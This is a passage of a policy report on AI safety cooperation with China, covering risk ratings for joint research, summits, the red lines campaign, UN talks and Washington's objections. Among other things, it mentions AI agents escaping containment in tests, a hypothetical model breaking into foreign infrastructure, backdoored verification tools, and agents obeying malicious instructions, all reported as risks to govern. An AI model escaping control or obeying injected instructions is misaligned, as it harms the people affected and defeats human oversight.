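| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols rank as the safest area to work on together, because people who write a standard mostly record what they all already know. Verification is nearly as safe, because checking a claim about a model does not usually improve the model. Shared infrastructure ranks as the least safe, because a computing cluster that can run safety experiments can also train a model for use as a weapon.

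These ratings are the authors' judgements, not based on measurements, and none is above "moderate". Someone who trusted China less could follow the same reasoning and rate every risk one step higher. The order would probably stay the same, and it is more useful than the ratings because a government can use it to decide where to begin. But Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks and leave the benefits of each kind of research to others, so an area could be rated low-risk partly because little happens in it.

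Even cooperation on standards, the safest kind, carries a political risk, because governments and companies use standards to favour their own industries. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues write that Chinese interests largely pushed some standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and that Chinese bodies then used the trade rules to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. They consider such abuse "more the exception than the rule" and still rate the risk as minimal. A China hawk would probably disagree, and this is one of the few places where the disagreement is about evidence and not about how much risk to accept.

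Protocols also include standards for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. Britain and China both want to keep Chinese weights away from terrorists, but a Western intelligence agency might not want Chinese companies to learn to protect them well. Bucknall and colleagues would share only the general framework and keep each country's security measures secret, as countries already do with encryption standards.

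### A hotline, an inspection and a joint test

Three possible projects show how much depends on the details. The first is a hotline for governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Washington and Beijing agreed to set up such a channel in September 2026. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate a hotline, but they considered shared standards for reporting incidents, which they classed under protocols.

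Suppose an American model escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. A warning from Washington would not teach anyone to build a better model. It would reveal something about the model's abilities, but Beijing might have learned that from the break-in anyway. The difficulty is that Washington may have to disclose other facts too. If the model had also broken into an American power station on the way, an honest report would show a rival that the station was vulnerable. The two governments would therefore need to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, and which facts they would share. No technical standard can stop a government from lying or staying silent, but neither side has to give the other access to its systems.

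Verification requires more access. Suppose the two countries had agreed not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and British and Chinese researchers were working together on ways to check compliance. Learning to measure how much computing power someone has used does not make a model more capable. The parties can also limit the checks to facts they have agreed to disclose, as with the cameras under Open Skies.

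The other risks are harder to avoid. Designing a device that reports on a chip from the inside may require detailed knowledge of the chip, though some proposed devices would work without knowledge of its design. Inspectors who count machines in a data centre will also see the locks and cameras. A partner could build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would make a backdoor harder to hide, though how much harder depends on the tool.

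Researchers can do much of the work on how to verify an agreement with published information, but actually verifying one means letting foreign inspectors or devices into a country's most valuable data centres. Joint research might still make inspections easier to accept, because neither side would have to rely on a tool the other had designed alone. But the work is at an early stage. Bucknall and colleagues call the methods for checking computing power "nascent" and describe mathematical proofs of safety as inadequate for language models.

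Joint testing of dangerous capabilities is the riskiest of the three. To test properly whether a model can help somebody make a deadly virus, AISI and a Chinese institute would need to know which steps are hard and what a correct answer looks like, which is knowledge that governments try to keep from spreading. They would also need to get the best performance out of the model to avoid underestimating it, and that is hard to separate from improving it. For example, the discovery that models did better on many tasks when told to "think step by step" helped with both testing and building them, and some developers now put the instruction directly into their reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability can also serve as a target for somebody who wants a model to have that ability.

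Siddiqui also co-wrote another Oxford report, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, published three months earlier. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents on AI to find where the two countries already agreed. They recommended that the governments discuss how to evaluate models for "dangerous capabilities" and how to keep such capabilities from terrorists and other private groups. Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluation among the riskier areas, but the two reports are compatible if the talks stay general. Officials can agree that both countries should test models for help with biological weapons, and even that developers should do so before release, without exchanging test questions. The risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe begin to apply when testers from the two countries work on a model together.

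Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still evaluate models together if they chose harmless subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased statements. However, Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh note American complaints that Chinese models censor themselves on political subjects to satisfy the authorities. A British and a Chinese institute could test a model's arithmetic together without trouble, but they might not agree on the correct answer to a question about Taiwan, so that test might fail even though it would give away no military secrets.

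Software for running tests is a better candidate for sharing. AISI has already released its own, Inspect, publicly, so Chinese researchers can use it without a formal agreement. Each side could then run its own secret tests on its own models and report the results in a form the other understands.

### When safety research improves the product

Hawks can reasonably object that safety research often makes AI more useful. Bucknall and colleagues themselves give the best-known example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to produce something harmful, but also better at following instructions, which did much to turn language models into products that people would pay for. Sharing the method with China purely for the sake of safety would therefore also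 have helped Chinese companies sell chatbots.

The same goes for reliability in general. An army will hesitate to use a system it cannot control, so a method that gives it control also removes a reason to hesitate. The nuclear locks of the 1960s did not raise this problem to the same degree, because a lock can be explained separately from the bomb. Nobody can remove the effects of human feedback from a model without changing how useful it is.

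Bucknall and colleagues accept that safety and capability can improve together, and that a country in the lead may refuse to cooperate for that reason. They add that in some cases this danger could even be a reason for a country not to do the research on its own. They propose choosing areas where safety research does little to improve capability.

This answers the objection for standards and verification, but not for the hardest case, which is methods for training models to behave well. These methods are central to AI safety, and they are also where a gain in safety most easily becomes a gain in performance. They are not among the four areas in the table. Bucknall and colleagues made clear that their list was incomplete, so the low ratings don't show that safety research as a whole is safe to share. They suggest that a country might give away a technique that reliably stopped AI from copying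 or improving itself without permission, provided it revealed no secrets. Whether that would be wise depends on how much the technique also improved the model, and on how much one fears an uncontrolled Chinese system compared with a capable one.

The risk of a joint project also depends on how much it adds to what China can already learn. Researchers published their work on human feedback, and Chinese companies could read it. If British scientists are going to publish a result anyway, writing it with a colleague in Beijing may add little. But papers leave out the practical knowledge that people pick up by working side by side. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Asian research laboratory, founded in 1998, drew on Chinese talent and gave the country's technology industry a considerable boost. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The United States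 benefited too, because in 2015 a team at the laboratory led by Kaiming He invented a new design for neural networks that greatly advanced the whole field. The hawkish objection is therefore strongest against long projects in a shared laboratory and weakest against a group drafting a standard.

A government that acted on the objection would also have to consider AI research outside safety. Around a quarter of Britain's AI research collaborations were with China, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of UK’s AI research collaborations done with China*. It would be odd to forbid a joint paper on verifying a treaty while allowing ordinary research meant only to make AI work better. American policy already creates some difficulties for would-be partners. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Britain's summit team visited in 2023, on its Entity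 List, which restricts exports to the organizations on it.

Some of the safer forms of contact have continued. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum visited Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how China and other countries regulate frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Bucknall and colleagues would also count shared scientific reviews as low-risk. They cite the interim version of the international AI safety report led by Bengio, which 30 countries worked on, including the United States and China. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the second edition the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. Such reviews summarize published research, so they leak very little, though governments may still try to influence the wording.

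### Where the institutes stand

The case for cooperation comes more from individual researchers than from the institutes that employ them, most clearly at GovAI. The paper on rivals has 22 authors, one of whom, Vinay Hiremath, gave GovAI as his affiliation. Trager was also GovAI's international governance lead, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Yet GovAI's list of its 2025 publications does not include the paper, and no title on the list mentions China.

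An earlier GovAI paper, *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), examined 26 large Chinese models and how the government, companies and universities had worked together on them. Ding and Xiao wrote it because readers of English had no detailed account of Chinese AI. Such a study can be as useful to China hawks as to advocates of engagement.

In September 2025, GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank, held a private discussion with 10 to 15 experts about Britain's place in international AI. They debated partnerships with the United States, middle-sized powers and China, and whether Britain could mediate between Washington and Beijing. The discussion was meant to inform research and did not commit GovAI to a position on engaging China. GovAI also wants to do more research for American policymakers, and its plans for 2026 include work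 on US competitiveness in AI. It has reasons to be careful about what it says on China, because it wants officials in Washington to listen and a US senator has already complained about it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more openly committed to engagement, since it convenes dialogues with Chinese participants as well as studying what they might discuss. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who sits on GovAI's board, is more outspoken than either institute. He and Loke wrote that the United States should be taking advantage of China's appetite for cooperation, "not shutting down" the opportunity. They also cited the decision to exclude Chinese institutions from the international network of AI safety institutes as one reason the prospects for cooperation had weakened.

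Neither ControlAI nor the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, had an author on Bucknall and colleagues' paper about rivals. Whatever ControlAI thinks about joint research, its campaign also concerns China, because it opposes the development of superintelligence anywhere. The international ban that Miotti and colleagues propose would achieve little if Chinese companies could ignore it, so China would have to sign it and there would have to be a way to check that China complied. That makes verification, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as one of the safer subjects for joint study, especially urgent for these campaigners.

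## French, Brussels and Geneva advocates of including China

Britain invited China to Bletchley mainly because China was one of the two leading developers of advanced AI. French and Brussels advocates of including China tend to start from the principle that every country should help write the rules for a technology that will affect it. Many of them would like to write those rules at the United Nations, where China is already a member and has a permanent seat on the Security Council.

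A host who invites China because of its laboratories can keep the guest list short and discuss what the laboratories are building. If the aim is universal rules, the host has to find wording that Rwanda, India and China can all accept, and frontier AI may end up as one item on a long agenda.

### France's objections to the Bletchley agenda

France signed the Bletchley Declaration, but its government never fully shared the British view of where the main danger lay. Pouget (2024), in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, described a report by the French government's AI commission, whose leader was also organizing the next summit. The commission largely dismissed the gravest risks as hype. It suggested that talk of them helped to justify barriers to new competitors, which would protect the dominant AI companies, most of them American.

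The commission objected in particular to a Biden administration order requiring American providers of computing power to tell the government when foreigners used it to train powerful models. The administration presented the order as a precaution, but the commission saw it as an attempt to slow down foreign AI, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American dominance. Pouget pointed out that American AI companies also had to report to the government. This weakens the complaint but doesn't refute it, since only foreigners would have their plans passed to another country's government.

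People who see American dominance as the problem have less reason to treat China as the opponent. President Emmanuel Macron has long argued for a European "third way" between the United States and China, and for open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. Chinese companies mostly favour open models too. Wu Zhaohui's plea for open-source AI had been off the agenda at Bletchley, but the French wanted to discuss openness. Pouget thought France would have to convince others that it was not just protecting its own companies, such as Mistral. France's interest in China raises the same doubt, because if France wants to reduce American dominance of AI, it has a commercial reason to include China, whatever it thinks about safety.

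France and China issued a joint statement on AI during Xi Jinping's visit to France in May 2024, before the Paris summit. They promised to address AI's "potential and actual risks" and strengthen global governance, according to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024). Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance* quotes Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who helped draft the statement, as saying the two countries agreed on ethics, safety and security "at a fundamental level". Zeng later signed the best-known French-led appeal for limits on AI.

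### The Paris summit and its declaration

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. China sent a much more senior official than it had to Bletchley. Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member, attended at France's invitation as Xi's special representative, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*.

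A working group on governance had spent seven months preparing for the summit. It brought together 29 states, six international organizations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, its French and Indian chairs, Singh and Verdier, called for a "strong, inclusive global governance framework" and wanted the group's work to feed into the UN. They also said that governance need not mean regulation, and could include codes of conduct and voluntary commitments. The group compiled a review of existing efforts to govern AI from what the organizations behind them reported, but did not publish it because its rapporteurs had neither the means nor the legitimacy to check those reports. Such a broad group can collect what organizations say they are doing, but its members have not given it the authority to verify those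 claims.

The final text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), sets six priorities: widening access to AI, making it open and trustworthy, encouraging innovation without concentrating the market, improving AI's effects on work, making it sustainable, and coordinating its governance internationally. In the one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised further work on transparency and on AI's threat to reliable information. They did not mention losing control of AI or its use to make weapons, and a footnote limits the whole text to civilian AI.

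The references to the UN are more specific. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to the plans in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact for an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance among all member states. This fits the approach to French diplomacy set out in the French Foreign Ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), which was to govern AI "autour de formats existants" (through existing bodies) such as the UN.

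The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) lists 58 states as signatories, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. That is about twice as many countries as signed at Bletchley. (The Élysée's earlier English list included Estonia twice and omitted Cambodia.) China signed, as did all 27 EU members, India, Brazil, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. RTHK (2025) reported that the United States and Britain did not.

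In signing the Paris text, China agreed that AI should be "human rights based" and endorsed reflection on human rights law, gender equality and linguistic diversity, language that fits poorly with its record. But it took on no enforceable obligation, and the signatories looked forward to the 2025 World AI Conference, China's annual event in Shanghai, as one of the next milestones in AI diplomacy. At that conference Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in the city. Iain Duncan Smith had complained before the Bletchley summit that an invitation gave Beijing standing for nothing in return. His complaint has more force here, because the Paris text lent some prestige to the event where China proposed the new organization.

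Even so, France and its partners did not include China in everything. The nine countries that founded the summit's main project, a platform for AI in the public interest, included Germany, India, Kenya and Chile, but not China.

*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, criticised the summit for turning to "boosterism" when it should have continued Bletchley's work on the dangers of frontier AI. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to include China for the sake of safety. China's signature in Paris shows that it will join a broad statement about fair access and sustainable growth, which few people doubted. The Paris signature is weaker evidence than the Bletchley one that China will discuss catastrophic risk.

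Some discussion of safety took place around the summit, including at a side event where Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, spoke alongside Yoshua Bengio. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), Fu complained that some major countries were trying to "shut down collaborative platforms". Fu and Bengio disagreed about open models. Bengio worried that bad actors could misuse them, while Fu thought that openness helped people find and fix flaws sooner. The French government's view on this was closer to Fu's.

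### The attempt to bring China to Évian

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the leaders' summit at Évian in June. Asia Business Daily's *Macron Considering Inviting Xi Jinping to Next Year's G7 Summit* relayed a Bloomberg report of November 2025 that Macron was discussing with allies whether to invite Xi, and that Germany was broadly in favour. A French official would say only that Paris wanted to work with big emerging countries willing to help correct "global imbalances".

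Japan objected. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, stressed the unity of a group that shared "basic values and strategic interests", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Wary of Potential G-7 Summit Invite to China* (2025). He spoke on 5 December, the last day of Macron's state visit to China. During the visit, Macron and Xi issued a statement on global governance that built on their 2024 declaration about AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement Between the People’s Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025). They also reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's authority, as GMT8 Press' *Joint Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025) records.

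In March 2026 the Élysée announced that China would not be at Évian. Diplomatic sources told Reuters that France "had tried to invite Beijing" (Rose, 2026, *G7 leaders’ June summit to include India, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya*). French officials said that China still questioned the legitimacy of a "club of rich countries". So France did more than consider an invitation, but it is unclear whether Xi turned down a formal offer or France, knowing what Tokyo and Beijing thought, never made one.

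A French official told Rose that the countries France had invited instead were all democracies and market economies that respected the rules of international cooperation. This was the allies-first argument, though France had just tried to invite China. The description also doesn't fit the final guest list well, because it included Egypt, which few people would call a democracy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Egypt as a partner country alongside India, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya. The G7 has always had an unwritten rule that members must be democracies, according to *Trump and other G7 leaders are meeting without China* (ABC News, 2026), though Donald Trump said in 2025 that letting China in was "not a bad idea".

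Macron wanted Xi at Évian chiefly to discuss trade rather than AI, because France feared that China's huge surplus would damage European industry and perhaps set off a financial crisis. Leaders did discuss AI at a working lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral, covering supply chains, infrastructure and how to share information about incidents. At the close of the summit, Macron called for stronger international regulation, according to dpa's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. Tanner and colleagues name no Chinese company among the guests. The French presidency had said it wanted to work towards a "consensus mondial" (global consensus) on AI safety, but it held its main conversation on the subject without China, which ranks second in AI.

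### The call for red lines

The most prominent continental campaign on AI safety asks for more than France has asked for. On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. CeSIA in Paris, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, set it up, and the first two now manage it. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asks governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations had signed the call at its launch, and the totals later passed 300 and 90.

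The organizers use "red line" to mean a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow in any circumstances. They leave the list of red lines to scientists and diplomats rather than endorse a particular one, but the Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples. Governments could forbid letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or releasing a system that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. They could also forbid developing AI that copies or greatly improves itself without human permission, or that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

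Four of the best-known signatories are Chinese. Three are at Tsinghua University: Andrew Yao, who has won the Turing Award; Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu; and Xue Lan, a dean. The fourth, Yi Zeng, helped to draft the Franco-Chinese declaration and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He wrote that "it takes the World to save ourselves and our next generations". His institute also signed, as did the Shanghai AI Research Institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the American Entity List. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, signed alongside these mainland institutions.

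The Beijing laboratory Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, also signed the call as a company. None of the leading American developers did, although individual employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. A company's signature is a more public commitment than an employee's, but Z.ai risked little by signing, since the call does not ask companies to do anything until governments agree. Its signature also does not commit the Chinese government. The campaign has good evidence of support from Chinese scientists, fair evidence from one Chinese company, and much less from Chinese officials.

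### Why the campaigners want China in the agreement

The organizers seldom single out China. They want "all advanced AI providers" to answer to the same limits, which has to include Chinese ones. Their two main reasons for a treaty covering every country are that companies could otherwise move to wherever the rules were loosest, and that even governments "divided by economic or geopolitical rivalries" share an interest in preventing disasters that cross borders.

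CeSIA made the second argument more bluntly in May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, in a newsletter issue named *Téléphone rouge* after the Cold War hotline. CeSIA imagined criminals or terrorists with AI that could break through the defences of hospitals, power grids and armies. In that case, it wrote, cooperation would become "la seule façon de poursuivre égoïstement son intérêt national", the only way to pursue the national interest selfishly. Like Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning, this argument does not depend on trust. The main difficulty, according to CeSIA, is that diplomats are used to nuclear arsenals that take a decade to build, whereas AI changes within months.

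The historical precedents only partly support the campaigners' case. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that enemies can agree, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it set up a body to check compliance, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The campaigners also cite the treaty banning landmines, which smaller countries made without the biggest military powers, as a reason to think a treaty could start without China or the United States. That approach may suit landmines, which many countries possess, but a ban on dangerous frontier AI would restrain hardly anyone capable of breaking it if neither of the two main developers joined.

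They are similarly divided on whether to wait for the great powers. In February 2026 an AI summit in Delhi produced a declaration that used the word "voluntary" 15 times, by CeSIA's count. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to check that countries were keeping to common red lines. It blamed the weak text partly on the Trump administration, which "totally" rejected global governance of AI, but added that "le verrou américain n'empêche pas d'autres pays d'avancer" (the American veto does not stop other countries from moving forward). The campaign's website, however, counts Vice-President JD Vance among the leaders who have spoken up for binding guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with CeSIA's account of the administration.

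The organizers say less about how China would fit into the institutional arrangements. They suggest that the international network of AI safety institutes, which launched without China, could help verify an agreement. Beijing is unlikely to accept inspection by a network it does not belong to, so either the network would have to admit China or the parties would need a new body.

Surveillance poses another problem. One of the campaign's example red lines would ban AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and the organizers note that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted this principle in 2021. China was one of them, yet its authorities use such tools much more widely than European ones do. A China hawk would say this shows that China doesn't keep its promises, though the UNESCO text was a recommendation, not a treaty. At six workshops after the launch, the organizers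 found that participants kept returning to the same six dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. Surveillance was not among them. Leaving it out of the red lines would make agreement with Beijing easier, but the campaign would lose some support among human rights groups.

The workshops are an encouraging sign of what experts can agree on. But the organizers do not name China among the governments represented, which they say included Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement that the call demanded.

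### The United Nations in Geneva

The Global Dialogue that the Paris signatories had promised took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Representatives of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Tanner and colleagues write that this was the first time all 193 UN members discussed AI together with companies, researchers and civil society. China took part on the same terms as everyone else, so nobody had to argue for inviting it.

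In the EU's statement, Roberto Viola of the European Commission argued that governments needed a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Both points apply to Washington as much as to Beijing. The UN's new 40-member scientific panel, chaired by Bengio and Ressa, was meant to supply that baseline, and it presented its first report at the meeting. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. That probably helps keep both China and the United States involved, but it leaves governments to draw the conclusions, and they disagree about what those should be.

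The universal approach is limited because most UN members have little control over what AI gets built, even though they can outvote the United States and China in the General Assembly. According to the panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for the other 191 members.

Before the meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is also the subject on which China has been most active at the UN. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on it by consensus, with more than 140 countries in support, according to Fu. European advocates who take AI safety to the UN in order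 to include China will therefore meet many other members who prefer China's agenda to theirs. Poor countries have good grounds for wanting access, and advocates need not stay away, but a universal forum is an unlikely place to settle detailed limits on frontier models.

The Simon Institute in Geneva tries to improve UN negotiations, so it works in settings where China's delegation is present, whether or not it has a policy on China. The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels has signed the red lines call, which commits it to supporting a binding international agreement but not to any particular way of dealing with Beijing.

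Andrea Renda of CEPS, an EU policy think tank in Brussels, is one of Tanner's co-authors. Their paper came out of a private discussion in July 2026, where participants were fairly sceptical of both great powers. They thought China's World AI Cooperation Organization was more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments; 29 countries had signed up to it, none of them Western. Several also questioned what Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure chip, AI and mineral supply chains, offered its members, and feared that the two initiatives together would split the world into camps. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on particular problems. The participants were anonymous and their views do not bind CEPS, but they were in effect conceding that universal forums depend on the two countries they are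 supposed to restrain.

The EU supports a UN forum that includes China, but it has also joined Pax Silica, a partnership that does not. It joined less than two weeks before Viola spoke in Geneva, as did Germany, Greece and the Netherlands.

### Direct work with China on rules and standards

Tom Abram of the Foundation for Strategic Research, a French institute, argues that the EU should deal more directly with China. In an interview for the Stockholm institute ISDP, *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), he said the question was "not whether to cooperate, but where and how". Europeans have long been able to work with China on climate change despite trade disputes, and Abram would add AI governance. Both sides regulate AI more than most, and cyber attacks and disinformation cross borders.

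Abram even thought the EU could learn from China. Chinese regulators have required labels on deepfakes since 2022, and newer rules require most AI-generated content to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. China also makes providers register many of their algorithms and models, which helps officials see what is in use. Europe could copy the labels fairly easily. The register would be harder to copy, because the Chinese rules are aimed especially at systems that could shape public opinion or "mobilize society", and the regulator that runs it also polices online speech. Abram accepted that Europe could not adopt it in the same form.

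This cooperation would be modest and would mostly concern ordinary products, not the loss of control that worries CeSIA. Abram also gave reasons it might not go far. European law tries to protect citizens from abuses, above all by the state, while Chinese law gives the state power to protect the social and political order. Some European officials suspect that China and the United States both favour global rules to keep Europe from catching up, and others see little need for regulation at all. After attending some of the expert dialogues on military AI, Abram nonetheless thought there were "real opportunities for convergence".

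Technical standards offer a more settled way to work together. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for risky systems, and European standards supply much of the detail on how to meet them. China is writing its own standards and wants to lead internationally. If the two sets diverge too far, testers in Europe and China will have trouble even comparing results. John Seaman of Ifri, a French foreign policy institute, therefore recommended common standards at the lowest technical level. He would send the international work to established bodies such as ISO and the IEC, which write standards for most industries and already bring Chinese and Western engineers together. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU* summarizes his proposals.

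Seaman was cautious about trusting China. He recommended that Europe and China each spell out how far foreign companies may take part in writing domestic standards. He also wanted the international standards bodies to strengthen their rules against "malign influence", and the EU to give priority to working with partners such as the United States. These conditions address the main risk that Bucknall and colleagues found in shared standards, that a government will bend them to favour its own industry. According to Abram, American experts are also still active in these bodies, as they no longer are in many international forums.

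The EU can also bind Chinese companies without Beijing's agreement. Any company that sells AI in Europe has to follow the AI Act, and the European market is large enough that many will comply. Abram warned Brussels against assuming that the rest of the world would copy its law, and pointed out that Europe depends on American and, in places, Chinese technology. The EU has postponed the act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months. The act covers only what companies offer in Europe, so it doesn't apply to a model that a Chinese laboratory trains and uses at home. Europeans could regulate such a model only through the kind of treaty that the red lines campaigners want.

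## The case for keeping China at a distance, in Washington and in Europe

The treaty that the red lines campaigners want would depend on China complying, or on inspectors catching violations. Many people in Washington don't expect either to happen. They make four arguments for keeping China at a distance, though some of them still want to talk to Beijing. They argue that a democratic lead in AI makes the world safer, that Beijing exploits international forums, that nobody can check its promises, and that talks endanger American controls on chip exports.

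### Agreement on chips, disagreement on talks

Washington's critics of China agree most about chips. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that the United States and its allies still control the "key chokepoints", meaning things China needs for AI but cannot yet make well enough itself, above all the machines for manufacturing advanced chips. The committee thinks gaps in American policy and enforcement waste this advantage. Its investigators found that China smuggles restricted chips and also legally buys large volumes of advanced ones, according to the committee's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*.

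The Institute for Progress (IFP) opposed the sale to China of a new Nvidia chip, the B30A, which would have had half the performance of Nvidia's flagship at half the price. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) explained that a Chinese company could have matched an American company's computing power for the same money by buying twice as many chips.

There is less agreement about talks. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the Select Committee, says the United States is in "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) takes no institutional positions, and one of its researchers, Daniel Remler, has argued both for tougher treatment of Chinese AI and for talks with Xi Jinping. In *Red Lines* (2026), he called for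 tighter export controls and investment restrictions. Coefficient Giving, which also funds GovAI in London, paid for that work.

In *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) examined Donald Trump's May 2026 meeting with Xi in Beijing. They worried less about a bad safety agreement than about issues the presidents had barely discussed, including Chinese hacking and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). They neither endorsed nor rejected a safety dialogue.

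### A lead as a safety measure

The argument for a democratic lead has three premises: that powerful AI is more dangerous if the Chinese Communist Party controls it than if a democracy does, that the United States can stay well ahead, and that staying ahead reduces the danger.

Remler makes the fullest case for the first premise. A 2017 law obliges every Chinese organization to help the intelligence services, and he argues that no company there has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse the party. American developers, by contrast, publish extensive documentation, submit to outside testing and answer to independent courts. Remler also cites a finding that AI agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those based on American models to follow malicious instructions.

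That finding is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's agents, but it can also support engagement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Select Committee that the United States had an interest in urging Chinese laboratories to improve their safety practices, because poor practices could affect Americans. His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), also favoured tough controls on anything that might help China's armed forces.

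American companies have not kept all their systems under control either. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) notes, in a summary of related work, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. Remler could reply that the public at least heard about these escapes.

On the second premise, the American lead in chips is enormous. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites IFP's estimate that American production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei's would equal between 62,000 and 160,000. The lead in models is much smaller. Remler estimates that the best Chinese systems have trailed American ones by 3 to 12 months over the past two years. Chan attributes their progress to more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented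 abroad and distillation, along with real innovation.

Chan thinks the controls have slowed China for now but may speed up its chip industry in the long run. Nvidia alone held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41%. In London, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argued that hardware controls would not be enough to stop China developing advanced AI.

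The third premise is the weakest. Remler himself points out that a Chinese model that can carry out a cyber attack without human help threatens American hospitals and power stations whether or not an American model is better. He therefore wants governments to measure what Chinese systems can do instead of ranking them against American ones. He still favours as large a lead as possible because it would reduce some risks, but he does not think it would eliminate any.

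### What Beijing gains from a forum

Remler also describes a long Chinese campaign to make the United Nations the main place for governing AI. Beijing can build coalitions of developing countries there and exclude non-governmental organizations. China's 2023 and 2025 proposals make state sovereignty the organizing principle, which Remler sees as the international version of the party's control at home.

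Part of the difficulty is that "safety" can mean different things to different governments. A Chinese government framework from 2025 lists "challenges to existing social order" among AI's safety risks. A British minister and a Chinese minister could therefore both sign a promise to make AI safe, with the British minister thinking of engineered viruses and the Chinese minister thinking of dissidents as well. Kevin Allison of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington institute with offices in London and Brussels, says that Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the party. He was writing in a set of short comments by nine contributors, published in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026).

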